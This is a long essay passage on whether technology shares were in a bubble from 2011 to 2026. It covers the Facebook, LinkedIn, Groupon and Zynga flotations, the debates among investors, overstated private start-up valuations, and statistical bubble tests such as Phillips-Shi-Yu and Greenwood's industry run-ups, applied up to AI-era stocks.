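By early 2011, DST and Goldman Sachs were investing in Facebook at a $50 billion valuation. In February, JPMorgan planned a social-media fund for its wealthy clients. McDonald (2011), in *Beware the Facebook/Twitter/ Zynga/Pandora/HuffPo bubble!*, took the plan as the strongest sign yet of a new internet bubble.

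The best-known warning came from The Economist on 14 May. Its leader *The new tech bubble* (2011) reported that private trades valued Facebook at $76 billion, more than Boeing or Ford, and the messaging network Twitter at $7.7 billion. Microsoft had just agreed to pay 400 times operating income for Skype. The magazine conceded that Facebook might be the next Google and that some bets would pay off. It was more worried about the weaker companies that would follow, at prices inflated by rich "angel" investors who weren't checking companies carefully enough, but it didn't predict when the bubble would end.

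LinkedIn, a network for professionals, went public the following week. It had hoped for a valuation of $3.3 billion, but its offer price of $45 a share valued it at about $4.3 billion, and its first-day closing price of $94.25 valued it at $8.9 billion. Its revenue in 2010 had been only about $243 million, and it expected no profit in 2011. Still, the economist Gary Becker, in *Another Tech Bubble in the Offing?* (2011), called the prospect of a bubble uncertain. His fellow blogger, the judge Richard Posner, thought LinkedIn's price-earnings ratio was a symptom of a bubble, but that a collapse was "no sure thing". In *Is There a Social-Network Bubble?* (2011), Posner added that a collapse would do the economy little harm, because the whole industry employed only a few thousand people.

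Two weaker companies went public before the end of the year. Groupon, which sold discount coupons online, did so in November at $20 a share, which valued it at about $12.7 billion. It had earlier turned down $6 billion from Google, according to Big Think's *Dot-com Bubble 2.0*. Zynga, which made games played on Facebook, followed in December at $10 a share, less than the $14 or so that private investors had paid in February.

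### Andreessen, Horowitz and Blank

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape, gave the most quoted reply. At a conference in June 2011, he said that nobody thinks there is a bubble during one, so he hoped for lots of stories about a bubble. Mitchell (2011), in *If it looks like a bubble and walks like a bubble…*, answered that widespread worry is itself a sign of a bubble. Neither rule fits the record, because The Economist and Barron's warned loudly before the crash of 2000, and equally loud warnings in 2011 came before a long rise in technology shares.

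Andreessen made a better argument in *Why Software Is Eating the World* in August 2011. He reasoned that if investors were irrationally enthusiastic about technology, Apple would not be trading at 15 times profit, about the same as the average company. He also pointed to real revenue, including more than $700 million at Groupon in 2010. A month later, Groupon cut that figure to $313 million because it had been counting money it owed to shops and restaurants. Andreessen had disclosed that his firm owned part of Groupon, Facebook, Twitter and Zynga.

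His business partner Ben Horowitz debated Blank on The Economist's website that summer. Horowitz relied on the same low price-earnings ratios, and Blank replied that investors in a bubble chase new companies, not established ones. Horowitz answered that in 1999 investors had also bid up established companies such as Cisco. He was right about 1999, but a bubble can involve fewer companies, and Apple's low price-earnings ratio was little evidence of whether Groupon was worth $12.7 billion.

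In *Debating the Tech Bubble with Steve Blank* (2011), Horowitz also asked how predicting a bubble with no time frame could be useful. By the signs Blank listed, such as high private valuations and heavy traffic in Silicon Valley, the last mania had begun in August 1995, and an investor who left then would have missed most of the boom.

Blank had defined a bubble as a rapid rise far above fundamental value, followed by a spectacular crash, so nobody could confirm one until after the crash. In *Are You the Fool at The Table?* (2011), he then made the dispute measurable by asking whether the next hundred or more technology IPOs would be worth their offering price in eight years. In his closing statement, carried by Vator, he predicted that within five to ten years most would be worth a fraction of that price, and a few "much, much more".

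Horowitz's closing piece, *The Incredible Sinking Bubble* (2011), noted that LinkedIn had fallen 30% since Blank quoted its price and that the Chinese social network Renren had fallen by more than half, while 68% of the debate's voters believed there was a bubble. He took this as proof that fear outweighed greed. The price declines were odd evidence for that, because Blank had predicted that prices would fall.

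### More revenue and later flotations

The optimists' strongest evidence was about the businesses. In *Bubble Trouble?* (2011), Horowitz calculated that companies that went public in 1998 had average revenue of $120 million and average losses of $65 million. Technology companies that had gone public since the start of 2010 averaged more than $300 million in revenue. Two billion people were online, compared with about 55 million in Netscape's day, and running a basic internet application cost $1,500 a month, down from $150,000.

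He also compared fundraising by venture capital firms, which invest in young private companies. They raised more than $200 billion from 1998 to 2000, after adjusting for inflation, but under $55 billion from 2008 to 2010. The second period included the banking crisis, so the comparison favors an optimistic view. Still, investors clearly were not yet putting money into start-ups on the scale of 1999.

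Companies also stayed private much longer. Amazon went public three years after its founding, at a value of about $440 million. Facebook went public after eight years, at more than 200 times that value. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2021), in *Private or Public Equity?*, find that late-stage start-ups were raising larger sums privately, from a growing pool of investors. American law also made it easier to stay private. Until 2012 a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to publish its accounts, which removed much of the reason to stay private. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000.

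As a result, private investors received more of the gains. Facebook's shares rose about 43% a year between Microsoft's purchase and the flotation, compared with the 19% a year that Galloway gives for their first decade on the stock market. Pessimists also had less influence, because it is hard to sell short a company whose shares don't trade. The problem that Ofek and Richardson described in internet shares was therefore worse for private companies.

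### Facebook's flotation

Facebook went public on 18 May 2012 at $38 a share, which valued it at about $104 billion. That was roughly 100 times its 2011 profit, the kind of ratio Jeremy Siegel had called a sucker bet in March 2000. The shares closed the first day at $38.23 and had dropped to $17.73 by 4 September. This 54% drop in less than four months counts as a crash.

The critics were worried because people were moving from computers to phones, where Facebook showed almost no advertisements. The company had said so before the flotation. Investors also feared the end of the lock-ups, when employees and early backers could sell their shares. But when the largest lock-up ended on 14 November, freeing about 800 million shares, the price rose 13%.

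Facebook solved the phone problem faster than almost anyone expected. Ads on phones brought in 41% of its advertising revenue by the second quarter of 2013, and in August the shares closed above the $38 flotation price again. On the same assumptions as before (a return of 10% a year and a final price-earnings ratio of 30), that price required a profit of about $9 billion in 2022, which Facebook passed in 2016. Facebook had therefore justified a ratio of 100, which Siegel had not found any large company to have done.

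The Economist's warning had a similar history. The $76 billion valuation it cited for Facebook equals about $28 a share, and the shares traded below that price for most of the year from July 2012. In May 2016, five years after the article, they cost almost $120.

### Einhorn's basket and the Federal Reserve

In an April 2014 letter, the hedge-fund manager David Einhorn told his investors that there was a "clear consensus" that this was the second technology bubble in 15 years. He described it as an echo of the first, with fewer large companies and less public enthusiasm. MacroBusiness' *Einhorn shorts the tech bubble* (2014) prints much of the letter.

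One of his complaints was that many technology companies paid employees partly in shares and then left this cost out of the profits they advertised. An investor could check this in the accounts without any theory of bubbles. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, spends $85 million in cash and gives employees shares worth $20 million. It can advertise a profit of $15 million, but it has lost $5 million once the shares are counted. Existing shareholders bear the cost of the shares because they now own less of the company.

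Einhorn sold short a basket of shares, each of which he thought would fall at least 90% if investors returned to traditional valuation methods. He did not say when that would happen. He kept each bet small because a short seller loses more the further a price rises and, as he put it, "twice a silly price is not twice as silly". *Greenlight Recoups in April After Betting Against Momentum* (Taub, 2014) reports that his fund gained 4.2% that April.

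Small bets against stocks are still risky, because one stock that soars can cost more than many correct calls earn, as in Scott Sumner's example of the hundred assets. With equal bets, one tenfold rise loses more than nine falls of 90% earn. Einhorn's baskets had included Amazon and Netflix, according to Fortune (2020), and Amazon rose nearly tenfold between his letter and October 2020. By then he had started another basket and was saying that he had "prematurely identified" a bubble in early 2016.

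The Federal Reserve's warning of 15 July 2014 was much narrower. In its report to Congress, the Federal Reserve (2014) put the whole market's valuation not far above its historical average. It called some sectors "substantially stretched", particularly smaller social-media and biotechnology firms, because prices were high relative to expected earnings. According to Carrier Management (2014), the Federal Reserve had not commented on one sector's share prices for 14 years. CNNMoney (2014) reported that the market hardly reacted, with the Nasdaq losing a little over 0.5% that day.

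Whether the Fed's warning proved right depends heavily on the word "smaller". Facebook's shares tripled over the next five years, while the S&P 500 returned around 70% with dividends. Twitter's shares cost about $38 both on the day of the warning and five years later. Business Recorder had used Twitter to illustrate the warning because it was worth over $20 billion and had not made a profit. The review site Yelp lost about half its value, but Zynga doubled. As a warning about relative returns, the Fed's statement held up fairly well for the smaller firms, though it is unclear whether the Fed would have called Twitter small.

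### Cuban, Primack and Thompson

Mark Cuban had sold his internet company to Yahoo near the top of the first boom. On 4 March 2015, two days after the Nasdaq closed above 5,000 for the first time since 2000, he published *Why This Tech Bubble is Worse Than the Tech Bubble of 2000* on his blog, Blog Maverick. He was more concerned with angel investors than with the stock market. He counted 225,000 of them in America, many putting money into phone apps, and argued that they were worse off than people who bought stocks in 2000 because they could not sell. He had "absolutely" no doubt that most were already losing money.

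Dan Primack (2015) replied two days later, in *Mark Cuban is wrong about today's tech 'bubble'*, that almost all angel investors had to be rich to invest. He asked how losing all of a $5,000 investment in a start-up could be worse than losing $75,000 of $100,000 in dot-com shares. His argument is a good answer about who would suffer, but it does not show that the prices were right, and Primack accepted that they might be even more inflated than in 2000.

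Cuban's claim is hard to judge for the reason he gave himself. If an investment has no market price, nobody can see its value fall. Investors who can't sell also haven't necessarily overpaid. A sensible buyer pays less for something hard to sell, so there is a bubble in the strict sense only if buyers failed to ask for that discount. Cuban gave no evidence on whether they asked for it.

In April 2015 the technology analyst Ben Thompson published "It's Not 1999". Its opening, in Stratechery's *April 2015* (2015), recalls the ridicule in 2012 when Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for the photo-sharing app Instagram, which a bank estimated was worth $35 billion by 2015. No one had paid that price, and Instagram was the most favorable example he could have chosen. But he was right that 2015 was not a repeat of 1999, and he still stood by the article a decade later, when he called the AI boom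 a bubble.

### Why private valuations were overstated

All sides in these arguments quoted the headline valuations of private start-ups, meaning the price of a company's newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. That calculation would be correct if all the shares were alike, but the newest investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything.

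For example, suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each. Newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion. The company will later be sold for $1.6 billion or $40 million, with equal probability.

| | Sold for $1.6 billion | Sold for $40 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | $160 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Ordinary shares | $1,440 million | Nothing | $720 million |
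| Whole company | $1,600 million | $40 million | $820 million |

If we ignore the time they have to wait, the new investors paid $100 million for something worth $100 million. Nobody made a mistake, but the headline valuation is 22% too high because it counts ordinary shares at $10 when they are worth $8. Facebook had the same kind of gap in 2009, when DST bought preferred shares at a $10 billion valuation and employees' ordinary shares at a $6.5 billion valuation.

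Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, two finance professors, measured the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They read the legal filings of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, and used an option-pricing model to value each class of shares separately. Headline valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value. By those estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

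Some investors had stronger protection than the right to their money back. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a headline value of $6 billion, and promised the buyers extra shares if a flotation did not give them a 20% gain. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square floated at $9 a share in November 2015, newspapers could report that its value had halved, but the extra shares still gave these investors their 20% gain.

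Matthew Greenfield had made much the same point in a comment under Cuban's post. He wrote that he would invest in the taxi company Uber "in a heartbeat" at a headline value of about $43 billion if he had the right to be paid first and to receive twice his money, because he could then profit even if Uber was worth only $2.8 billion.

The reported prices were too high, as the sceptics suspected, and employees who valued their shares at the headline price overestimated what they were worth. But the results also give the optimists some support, because professional investors had bought a safer kind of share and so had not necessarily overpaid. The 48% estimate is less certain than the finding that prices were too high, because it depends more on the model's assumptions, especially about how widely a company's value might vary.

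### The six companies scored

The table uses each flotation price as the warning level because that was when the press debated the valuations most. Groupon's later prices are adjusted for a share consolidation. Figures in brackets are approximate S&P 500 returns over the same period, including dividends.

| Company and flotation | Price (first-day close) | Further rise by end of 2021 | Lasting fall below flotation price | After five years (market) | After ten years, or as stated (market) |
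|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, May 2011 | $45 ($94) | 500% | No | +190% (+70%) | +336% at takeover, December 2016 (+89%) |
| Groupon, November 2011 | $20 ($26) | 31% | Yes, with no recovery | −81% (+84%) | −94% (+350%) |
| Zynga, December 2011 | $10 ($9.50) | 47% | Yes, for over eight years | −73% (+107%) | −39% (+370%) |
| Facebook, May 2012 | $38 ($38) | 906% | Yes, for 14 months | +290% (+102%) | +406% (+265%) |
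| Twitter, November 2013 | $26 ($45) | 199% | Yes, for about two years | +35% (+76%) | +108% at takeover, October 2022 (+155%) |
| Snap, March 2017 | $17 ($24) | 389% | Yes, for 16 months | +130% (+97%) | −53% by end of 2025 (+230%) |

Five of the six companies spent at least a year below their flotation price, yet three beat the market over five years. The sceptics were clearly right about Groupon and Zynga and wrong about LinkedIn. They were arguably right about Twitter too, because even at Elon Musk's generous takeover price, investors who had bought at the flotation earned less than they would have in an index fund. Snap, which runs a messaging app, beat the market over its first five years, then lost most of its value within months.

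Blank's prediction that most companies going public would end up worth a fraction of their price fits only half of these companies, though a list of famous names probably makes the sector look better than it was. Fortune's *Not all bubbles are created equal* (2011), published the week LinkedIn went public, was more accurate. It predicted that many of the new companies would prove overvalued and lose value but survive as businesses, and said that some bubbles "simply deflate".

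Equal investments in all six stocks at their flotation prices gained about 82% over five years, slightly less than the market's 89%. But few members of the public could buy at those prices, and at the first-day closing prices the gain was only about 34%. LinkedIn explains part of the difference. Its shares cost $131 just before Microsoft offered $196 each in June 2016, so somebody who had bought at the first-day close was up 39% after five years, while the market had gained over 70%. Blank's suspicion of that first-day price was reasonable, although the takeover gave the people who had paid it a much better return.

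### Meta's fall and recovery

Facebook's shares reached $382 in September 2021, a month before the company renamed itself Meta. But since April Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users for advertising, the video app TikTok was taking some of Facebook users' time, and the company was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Its shares fell 26% on 3 February 2022. By 3 November they had fallen to $88.91, 77% below their peak 14 months earlier. They did not regain that peak until January 2024.

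| Date | Share price | Gain since flotation | S&P 500 with dividends | Who could claim to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2012 | $17.73 | −53% | +9% | Critics of the flotation |
| 7 September 2021 | $382 | +906% | +318% | Andreessen, Horowitz and Thompson |
| 3 November 2022 | $88.91 | +134% | +250% | Critics of the flotation, and anyone who had called $382 a bubble |
| 19 January 2024 | $383 | +909% | +364% | The optimists again |
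| End of 2025 | $660 | +1,637% | +574% | The optimists |

At the low of 2022, more than ten years after the flotation, investors who had bought Facebook at its flotation had done much worse than they would have in an index fund. The 2012 critics would have looked right that week and badly wrong 15 months later, though the company changed much less than its share price. Meta earned $23 billion in 2022, so investors at the low were paying about ten times profit, compared with 100 times at the flotation. The low price may have been a bigger mistake than the high one, an example of the excessive swings Robert Shiller has long described.

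In 2022, investors complained mainly that Meta was wasting money, and they seem to have been right about virtual reality. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* puts the virtual reality division's revenue since late 2020 at $10.8 billion and its costs at $83.2 billion. Meta's shares recovered because the company cut other costs and its advertising business grew again.

Someone who called Meta a bubble at $382 would have timed it perfectly, because the stock then fell 77% and stayed below $382 for more than two years. Yet a shareholder who bought that day and held was 73% ahead by the end of 2025, while the S&P 500 had returned about 61%. The warning was very useful to anyone who sold and bought back near the bottom, but it is much harder to say that $382 was above fundamental value.

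## Statistical tests and base rates for spotting a bubble, 2011 to 2026

The people who judged Yahoo, Amazon and Facebook while prices were rising relied on their own profit forecasts, so careful analysts could disagree about the same share. Economists and some investors have tried to replace this judgement with statistical rules that anyone can apply to past prices. They test whether prices are growing at an ever faster rate, count how often earlier run-ups ended in a crash, or measure how far a price has moved from its long-term trend.

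### Why a bubble that may burst has to grow quickly

The tests for accelerating prices come from the model of rational bubbles. Call the part of the price that rests only on resale B, the required return r, and the chance that the bubble survives the next year p. If the bubble bursts, B becomes worthless. If it survives, B grows at a rate g. Buyers earn their required return on average only if

p × (1 + g) × B + (1 − p) × 0 = (1 + r) × B

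which simplifies to

1 + g = (1 + r) / p.

If investors require a return of 8% and a bubble has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it must grow by 35% a year to make up for the risk that it bursts (1.08 / 0.8 = 1.35), as in the earlier example. A bubble with a 95% chance of surviving each year needs to grow by only 14%, while one with a 50% chance needs to grow by 116%.

The table adds a $10 bubble to the share with a fundamental value of $33.33, whose dividend is $1 next year and grows at 5% a year.

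| Year | Fundamental value | Bubble part | Price | Price growth in that year | Chance of lasting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33.33 | $10.00 | $43.33 | | 100% |
| 1 | $35.00 | $13.50 | $48.50 | 12% | 80% |
| 5 | $42.54 | $44.84 | $87.38 | 19% | 33% |
| 8 | $49.25 | $110.32 | $159.57 | 24% | 17% |

Without the bubble, the price would grow by 5% a year and stay at 33 times the next dividend. The bubble grows faster than that, so the price's growth rate rises each year as the bubble becomes a larger share of the price. An observer can look for this acceleration even without being able to measure fundamental value.

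### The Phillips, Shi and Yu procedure

The econometrician Peter Phillips and several colleagues developed the best-known way to look for it. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, start from a regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on others:

change in y this month = α + β × (y last month) + (effects of recent changes) + random error.

Here y is a price or, in their application, the ratio of the S&P 500's price to its dividends. If β is zero, the next change in y doesn't depend on its current level, and y is a random walk. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. If β is negative, y tends to return to its average. If β is positive, y tends to rise by larger amounts the higher it gets, which economists call explosive growth. The bubble part in the example grows at 35% a year, which gives a β of about 0.025 in monthly data.

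Random walks sometimes look explosive for a while by luck. Phillips and colleagues therefore divide the estimated β by its margin of error and compare the result with what simulated random walks produce. They also need to decide which months to include, and they handle this by trying almost every possibility:

1. They choose a shortest window. For the S&P 500 from January 1871 to December 2010, they used 36 months out of 1,680.
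2. For any given month, they run the regression on the 36 months up to that date, then on 37 months, and so on back to 1871. They keep the largest result.
3. They compare this largest result with a threshold that a random walk would exceed only 5% of the time under the same procedure. The threshold has to be higher than for a single regression, because the largest of many random numbers is usually large.
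4. The bubble starts in the first month above the threshold and ends in the first month back below it, provided that a minimum time has passed.

Doing this for every month takes about 1.35 million regressions. It is meant to correct a flaw in an earlier version of the test, which always started from the first month in the data. If a long history included an old bubble and its collapse, the series seemed to return to its average, which hid later bubbles. On the same S&P 500 data, the earlier version detected only two episodes and missed the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The newer one detected the crash of 1929, the post-war boom in 1954, October 1987, the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis, along with shorter episodes such as the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974.

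Some of the bubbles on that list are odd, because prices were collapsing in 1907 and 1974. The regression also gives a positive β when prices fall at an increasing rate, since lower prices then go with larger falls, so a user has to check which way prices were moving. There was a boom in 1954, but after that American shares did not fall 40% from a peak until the 1970s.

Phillips and colleagues test for the price pattern that a rational bubble would produce. Their test can be run before prices fall, but a positive result does not establish that the price is above fundamental value. They call such a result "exuberance", which may be rational or irrational, and note that changes in the required return can also make prices explosive for a time.

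### Dating the 1990s Nasdaq bubble

In *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2009; journal publication 2011), Phillips, Wu and Yu used the earlier version on the dot-com boom. They dated the start of exuberance to June 1995, a year and a half before Greenspan spoke of irrational exuberance, and argued that this gave his remark "empirical content".

June 1995 would have been a terrible signal to sell. The Nasdaq ended that month at 933, rose another 441% to its peak, and was still 19% above 933 at its low in October 2002. Greenspan's own date would have been a much better signal. The test's end date, September 2000, would also have been more useful, since the index finished that month at about 3,670, 27% below its peak, and then lost another 70%. Nobody could have acted on either of the test's dates, because the method did not yet exist.

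Other versions of the test give different dates. *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) allows for changes in how much prices swing and puts the start in April 1995. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the moving windows to inflation-adjusted Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2005. It finds a brief signal in May 1996, then nothing until November 1999, with the main episode ending in March 2000.

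An investor who sold at the end of November 1999, with the index at 3,336, would have missed a further rise of 51% and avoided a much larger fall. That timing is about as good as that of Warren Buffett's warning the same month. But the index was by then more than three and a half times its June 1995 level, so the choice between two reasonable versions of the same test matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues extended their data to 2025, the May 1996 signal disappeared, because the longer history raised both the shortest window and the threshold. Anyone who ran the test in 1996 would have had to make these choices without knowing which would later look right.

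### What happened after industries doubled

Greenwood and colleagues replied to Fama with a simpler approach. They collected every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had gained at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The industry had to include at least ten companies. They also required a good return over five years, so that a recovery from a slump would not count as a boom. Once an industry qualified, it could not qualify again for two years.

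This gave 40 run-ups. In 21 of them, the industry crashed, meaning it fell at least 40% from some point within the next two years. The average industry has a 14% chance of such a fall in any two-year period. The researchers repeated the count with lower and higher thresholds, and with industries in other countries since 1987.

| Two-year run-up, in total and above the market | American cases | Crashed within two years | Average return against the market over those two years | Foreign cases | Crashed within two years |
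|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None required | | 14% | +4% | | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

The chance of a crash rises with the size of the run-up, from 20% to 53% to 80%. The 80% figure comes from 12 crashes in 15 cases. Even if those cases were independent, which they are not, the true probability could plausibly be between about 52% and 96%.

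Average returns look much less alarming. After the 40 run-ups of 100%, shares gained 7% in the following year and were back where they started after two. This matched the market. The average combines industries that crashed, which lost 42% over two years, with the others, which gained 46%. American software companies appear in both groups because their shares had two such run-ups. After the first, in October 1992, they rose another 42% over two years, and after the second, in March 1999, they lost 36%.

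A crash also doesn't necessarily mean a loss for somebody who bought at the warning. In the industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked after five or six months. Precious-metal mining stocks met the warning criteria in December 1979, more than doubled again by the following September, and then fell 48%. That counts as a crash, but somebody who bought in December 1979 was 9% ahead after two years.

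Fama was therefore right that a large run-up does not by itself predict unusually poor returns against the market. But the strict use of "bubble" requires comparing returns with those on bonds or cash. Shares that had risen 100% earned 10 percentage points less than short-term government bills over the next two years, and those that had risen 125% earned 30 points less. With so few cases, the first gap could easily be luck, and the second is of borderline statistical significance.

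These numbers are still useful to a saver. Someone who sold an industry after it had doubled, and put the money in the wider market, gave up nothing on average and avoided even odds of a large loss or a large gain, which most people would prefer. A fund manager who bet against the industry would have had a much harder time, because he would have lost money during the further 30% rise first.

### Telling the crashes from the booms that lasted

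Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything besides price could separate the 21 crashes from the 19 other cases. Several features helped:

- **Volatility** had increased more in the industries that later crashed.
- **Share issues** were more common. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% within a year.
- **Young companies** had risen more than old ones.
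- **The price had accelerated.** An industry that doubles entirely in the second year is more dangerous than one that gains 41% in each year.
- **The whole market was expensive**, as measured by CAPE.

Heavy trading did not help identify bubbles, because it was just as common in booms that lasted. Sales growth did not help in the American data either, which is surprising, since one might expect growing sales to mark a justified boom.

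If researchers try enough features, some will appear to work by chance. Greenwood and colleagues tested 13 measures. Seven passed an ordinary statistical test, and five still passed after a correction for the number of measures tried. They also tried simple trading rules, such as selling an industry when its share issues exceeded the average for past crashes. Over one year, these rules almost never beat keeping the shares, but over two years, rules based on volatility, share issues or company age did. The researchers acknowledge that the rules benefit from hindsight, because an investor in 1929 could not have known the average for later crashes.

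### Richardson's criticism and Goetzmann's countries

Matthew Richardson, who had defended the word "bubble" for internet shares in his work with Eli Ofek, was sceptical of this evidence. In his slides, *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, he points out that a 40% drawdown is not very unusual. If a price moves randomly with no trend and has a yearly volatility of σ, its expected largest drawdown over T years is σ × √(πT/2). For the median industry, σ is 26%, which gives an expected largest drawdown of around 40% over two years, or about 33% with a normal upward trend.

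He also tested steep falls and found that they predict crashes too. An industry whose stock prices have just halved is more likely than average to have another large drawdown, even though nobody would call it a bubble. Large movements in either direction may simply identify industries whose prices have become volatile.

Greenwood and colleagues have a partial answer. Among industries with similar recent volatility, those with a run-up still crashed more often. Higher volatility should also make large gains more likely, but only 18% of industries gained another 40% over Treasury bills after a run-up of 100%, compared with 20% after one of 50%. This is reasonable evidence against Richardson's explanation, though the comparison is uneven. A crash counted from any peak within the two years, but a gain counted only if it remained at the end, so the precious-metal companies' huge fall was counted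 and their huge rise was not.

Richardson's complaint about the sample is harder to answer. Industries move together, so he estimates that the 40 cases contain about as much information as 20 independent ones, ten with a crash and ten without. It is hard to compare many features reliably across two groups of ten. The list of crashes supports his complaint, since the 21 crashes come from only about eight separate periods. Four are from 1928 and 1929, and five are from 1999 and 2000. The foreign cases help less than their number suggests, because many belong to the same worldwide booms.

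William Goetzmann found a much lower risk for whole countries. After a national market had doubled, the chance that it later gave back its gains was only about 10%, slightly more than the risk for markets in general. Greenwood and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each study defines a crash. Goetzmann counts only markets that returned to their level before the boom, so one that doubled again and then halved would not count. A national market is also more diversified than a single industry. His result is a good reason not to apply the 53% figure for industries to the S&P 500. The industry study also gives no figure for a single company such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI.

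These counts come closest to Fama's definition of a bubble as a rise that implies a predictable fall, but they don't measure fundamental value. Someone who called every industry that doubled a bubble, meaning that it would crash within two years, would have been wrong in 19 of the 40 cases. They would still have predicted crashes far better than someone who relied on the ordinary 14% chance.

### Distance from the long-term trend

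The investment firm GMO calls an asset a bubble when its price, adjusted for inflation, is more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. The standard deviation measures how far the price usually strays from that trend. If deviations followed a bell curve, the price would be that high about 2.3% of the time.

In *Valuing AI*, Jeremy Grantham (2026), who co-founded GMO, writes that the firm studied more than 300 such cases across all kinds of assets. A few prices never returned to their old trend, including oil after 1970 and shares in some developing countries such as India. In large developed stock markets, however, prices had returned to trend in every case. His American examples are the peaks of 1929, 1972 and 2000.

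The peak of December 2021 is the exception. In 2022 the S&P 500 fell 25% and the largest technology companies lost almost half their value, but prices began rising again before they had fallen to the trend. Grantham says the arrival of ChatGPT cut the decline short. By the end of 2025 the S&P 500 was more than 40% above its level at the end of 2021, without adjusting for inflation. Grantham still expects a return to trend "sooner or later".

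A forecast that prices will return to trend is ambiguous without a date, because the trend itself moves. Suppose the trend rises by 2% a year after inflation, and the inflation-adjusted price is 40% above it. An immediate return to trend would require a 29% fall. If the return took ten years, the price would have to fall only 13%, and after 17 years the trend would catch up with a price that had stayed flat. The undated forecast therefore covers both a crash and a long period of disappointing returns, which investors would want to prepare for in quite different ways.

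The exceptions are also a weakness. Grantham describes oil and India as cases where the assets' underlying value really changed, but GMO could know this only after prices had failed to fall back. The same explanation would apply to American shares if AI raises profits permanently. Grantham takes that possibility seriously in his essay and compares AI's importance to that of the railways.

The two-sigma rule uses the old trend as a stand-in for fundamental value, so it is the closest of the three methods to the usual economic definition of a bubble. This works well when profits keep growing at their old rate and badly when a new technology changes that rate, which is when investors are most likely to want a test for bubbles.

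### Explosive-price tests on AI shares

By 2025 researchers were applying the Phillips tests to the "Magnificent Seven", investors' name for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the carmaker Tesla. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) reported bubbles lasting from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all seven stocks except Apple. *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026) again found exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

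Sarkar and Wells suspected that such results come too easily. The original test of Phillips, Wu and Yu assumes that the size of random price swings stays constant. AI shares swing far more at some times than at others, and a burst of large random moves can push the result over a threshold meant for calm markets. When Sarkar and Wells applied the original test to large technology and chip companies, it was positive for 10 of the 11 they could check in 2018 to 2020 and for 11 of 12 in 2022 to 2026. With so many positives in both periods, the test is little help in deciding which companies to avoid.

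Their own version has thresholds that allow for persistent changes in volatility, and uses a separate threshold for the end of a bubble. To ignore brief jumps, they also require the result to stay above the first threshold for two months. With these changes they found the following:

- Tesla was explosive from June 2020 to March 2021.
- Nvidia was explosive from November 2023 to September 2024, though one of their charts gives January to August 2024.
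- Broadcom, which makes chips and network equipment for data centres, had a shorter and weaker episode.
- Three episodes were still under way when their data ended in 2026. They began in September 2025 for the chip manufacturer TSMC, and in October 2025 for Alphabet and the memory-chip maker Micron.
- The Nasdaq as a whole showed no exuberance between 2020 and 2026.

The evidence for individual companies is weaker than these dates suggest. Sarkar and Wells set the threshold for the start of explosive growth so that a random walk would cross it about 10% of the time. They calculated a range of plausible growth coefficients for each company from 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's range was entirely high enough to indicate explosive growth. For most of the others, including Nvidia, the data could not rule out a random walk.

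Sarkar and Wells call the end of an episode a "collapse", but Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after their episode ended. That was about three times the price when the episode began. Tesla's shares did crash later, falling 74% between November 2021 and January 2023. But even their low of $108 was at least 50% above the price in June 2020, when the test first signalled a bubble. The test correctly identified an unusual price rise in both companies, but shareholders who sold at the start of either episode would have missed gains that lasted for years.

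### How a useful technology can look like a bubble

Chen and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a new technology can make prices explosive even without a bubble. This matters outside universities because the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies the Phillips, Shi and Yu test to house prices.

Suppose, for example, that investors know a company will make a special payment of $100 per share in ten years. At a required return of 8%, that payment is worth $46 today, $50 after one year and $93 after nine. This part of the share price grows by 8% a year, exactly as a rational bubble would if it had no chance of bursting, and vanishes once the company makes the payment. The price would rise faster and faster and then collapse, even though every buyer paid the right amount.

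In the model of Chen and colleagues, the special payment is replaced by a period of faster dividend growth. The technology adds little at first, then more, and then less as the economy finishes adopting it. Let δ be the extra growth in each future period. In logarithms, the fundamental price is

price = dividend + constant + T, where T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

and ρ is a discount factor of about 0.97 a year. T is the value today of extra growth still to come. It rises before and during the early part of adoption, and later falls back to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the standard test must then find bubbles too often, and that with enough data it will almost always find one. In simulations without any bubble, a test that should be wrong 5% of the time was wrong 93% of the time when they used prices, and 100% when they used the ratio of prices to dividends.

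The proof shows that a positive test result is not enough to establish a bubble in a technology boom. The test's error rate in practice is less certain, because it depends on how large the technology's effect is and how early investors understand it. In one variant, where investors learn about the technology over time, the false-alarm rate was 29%.

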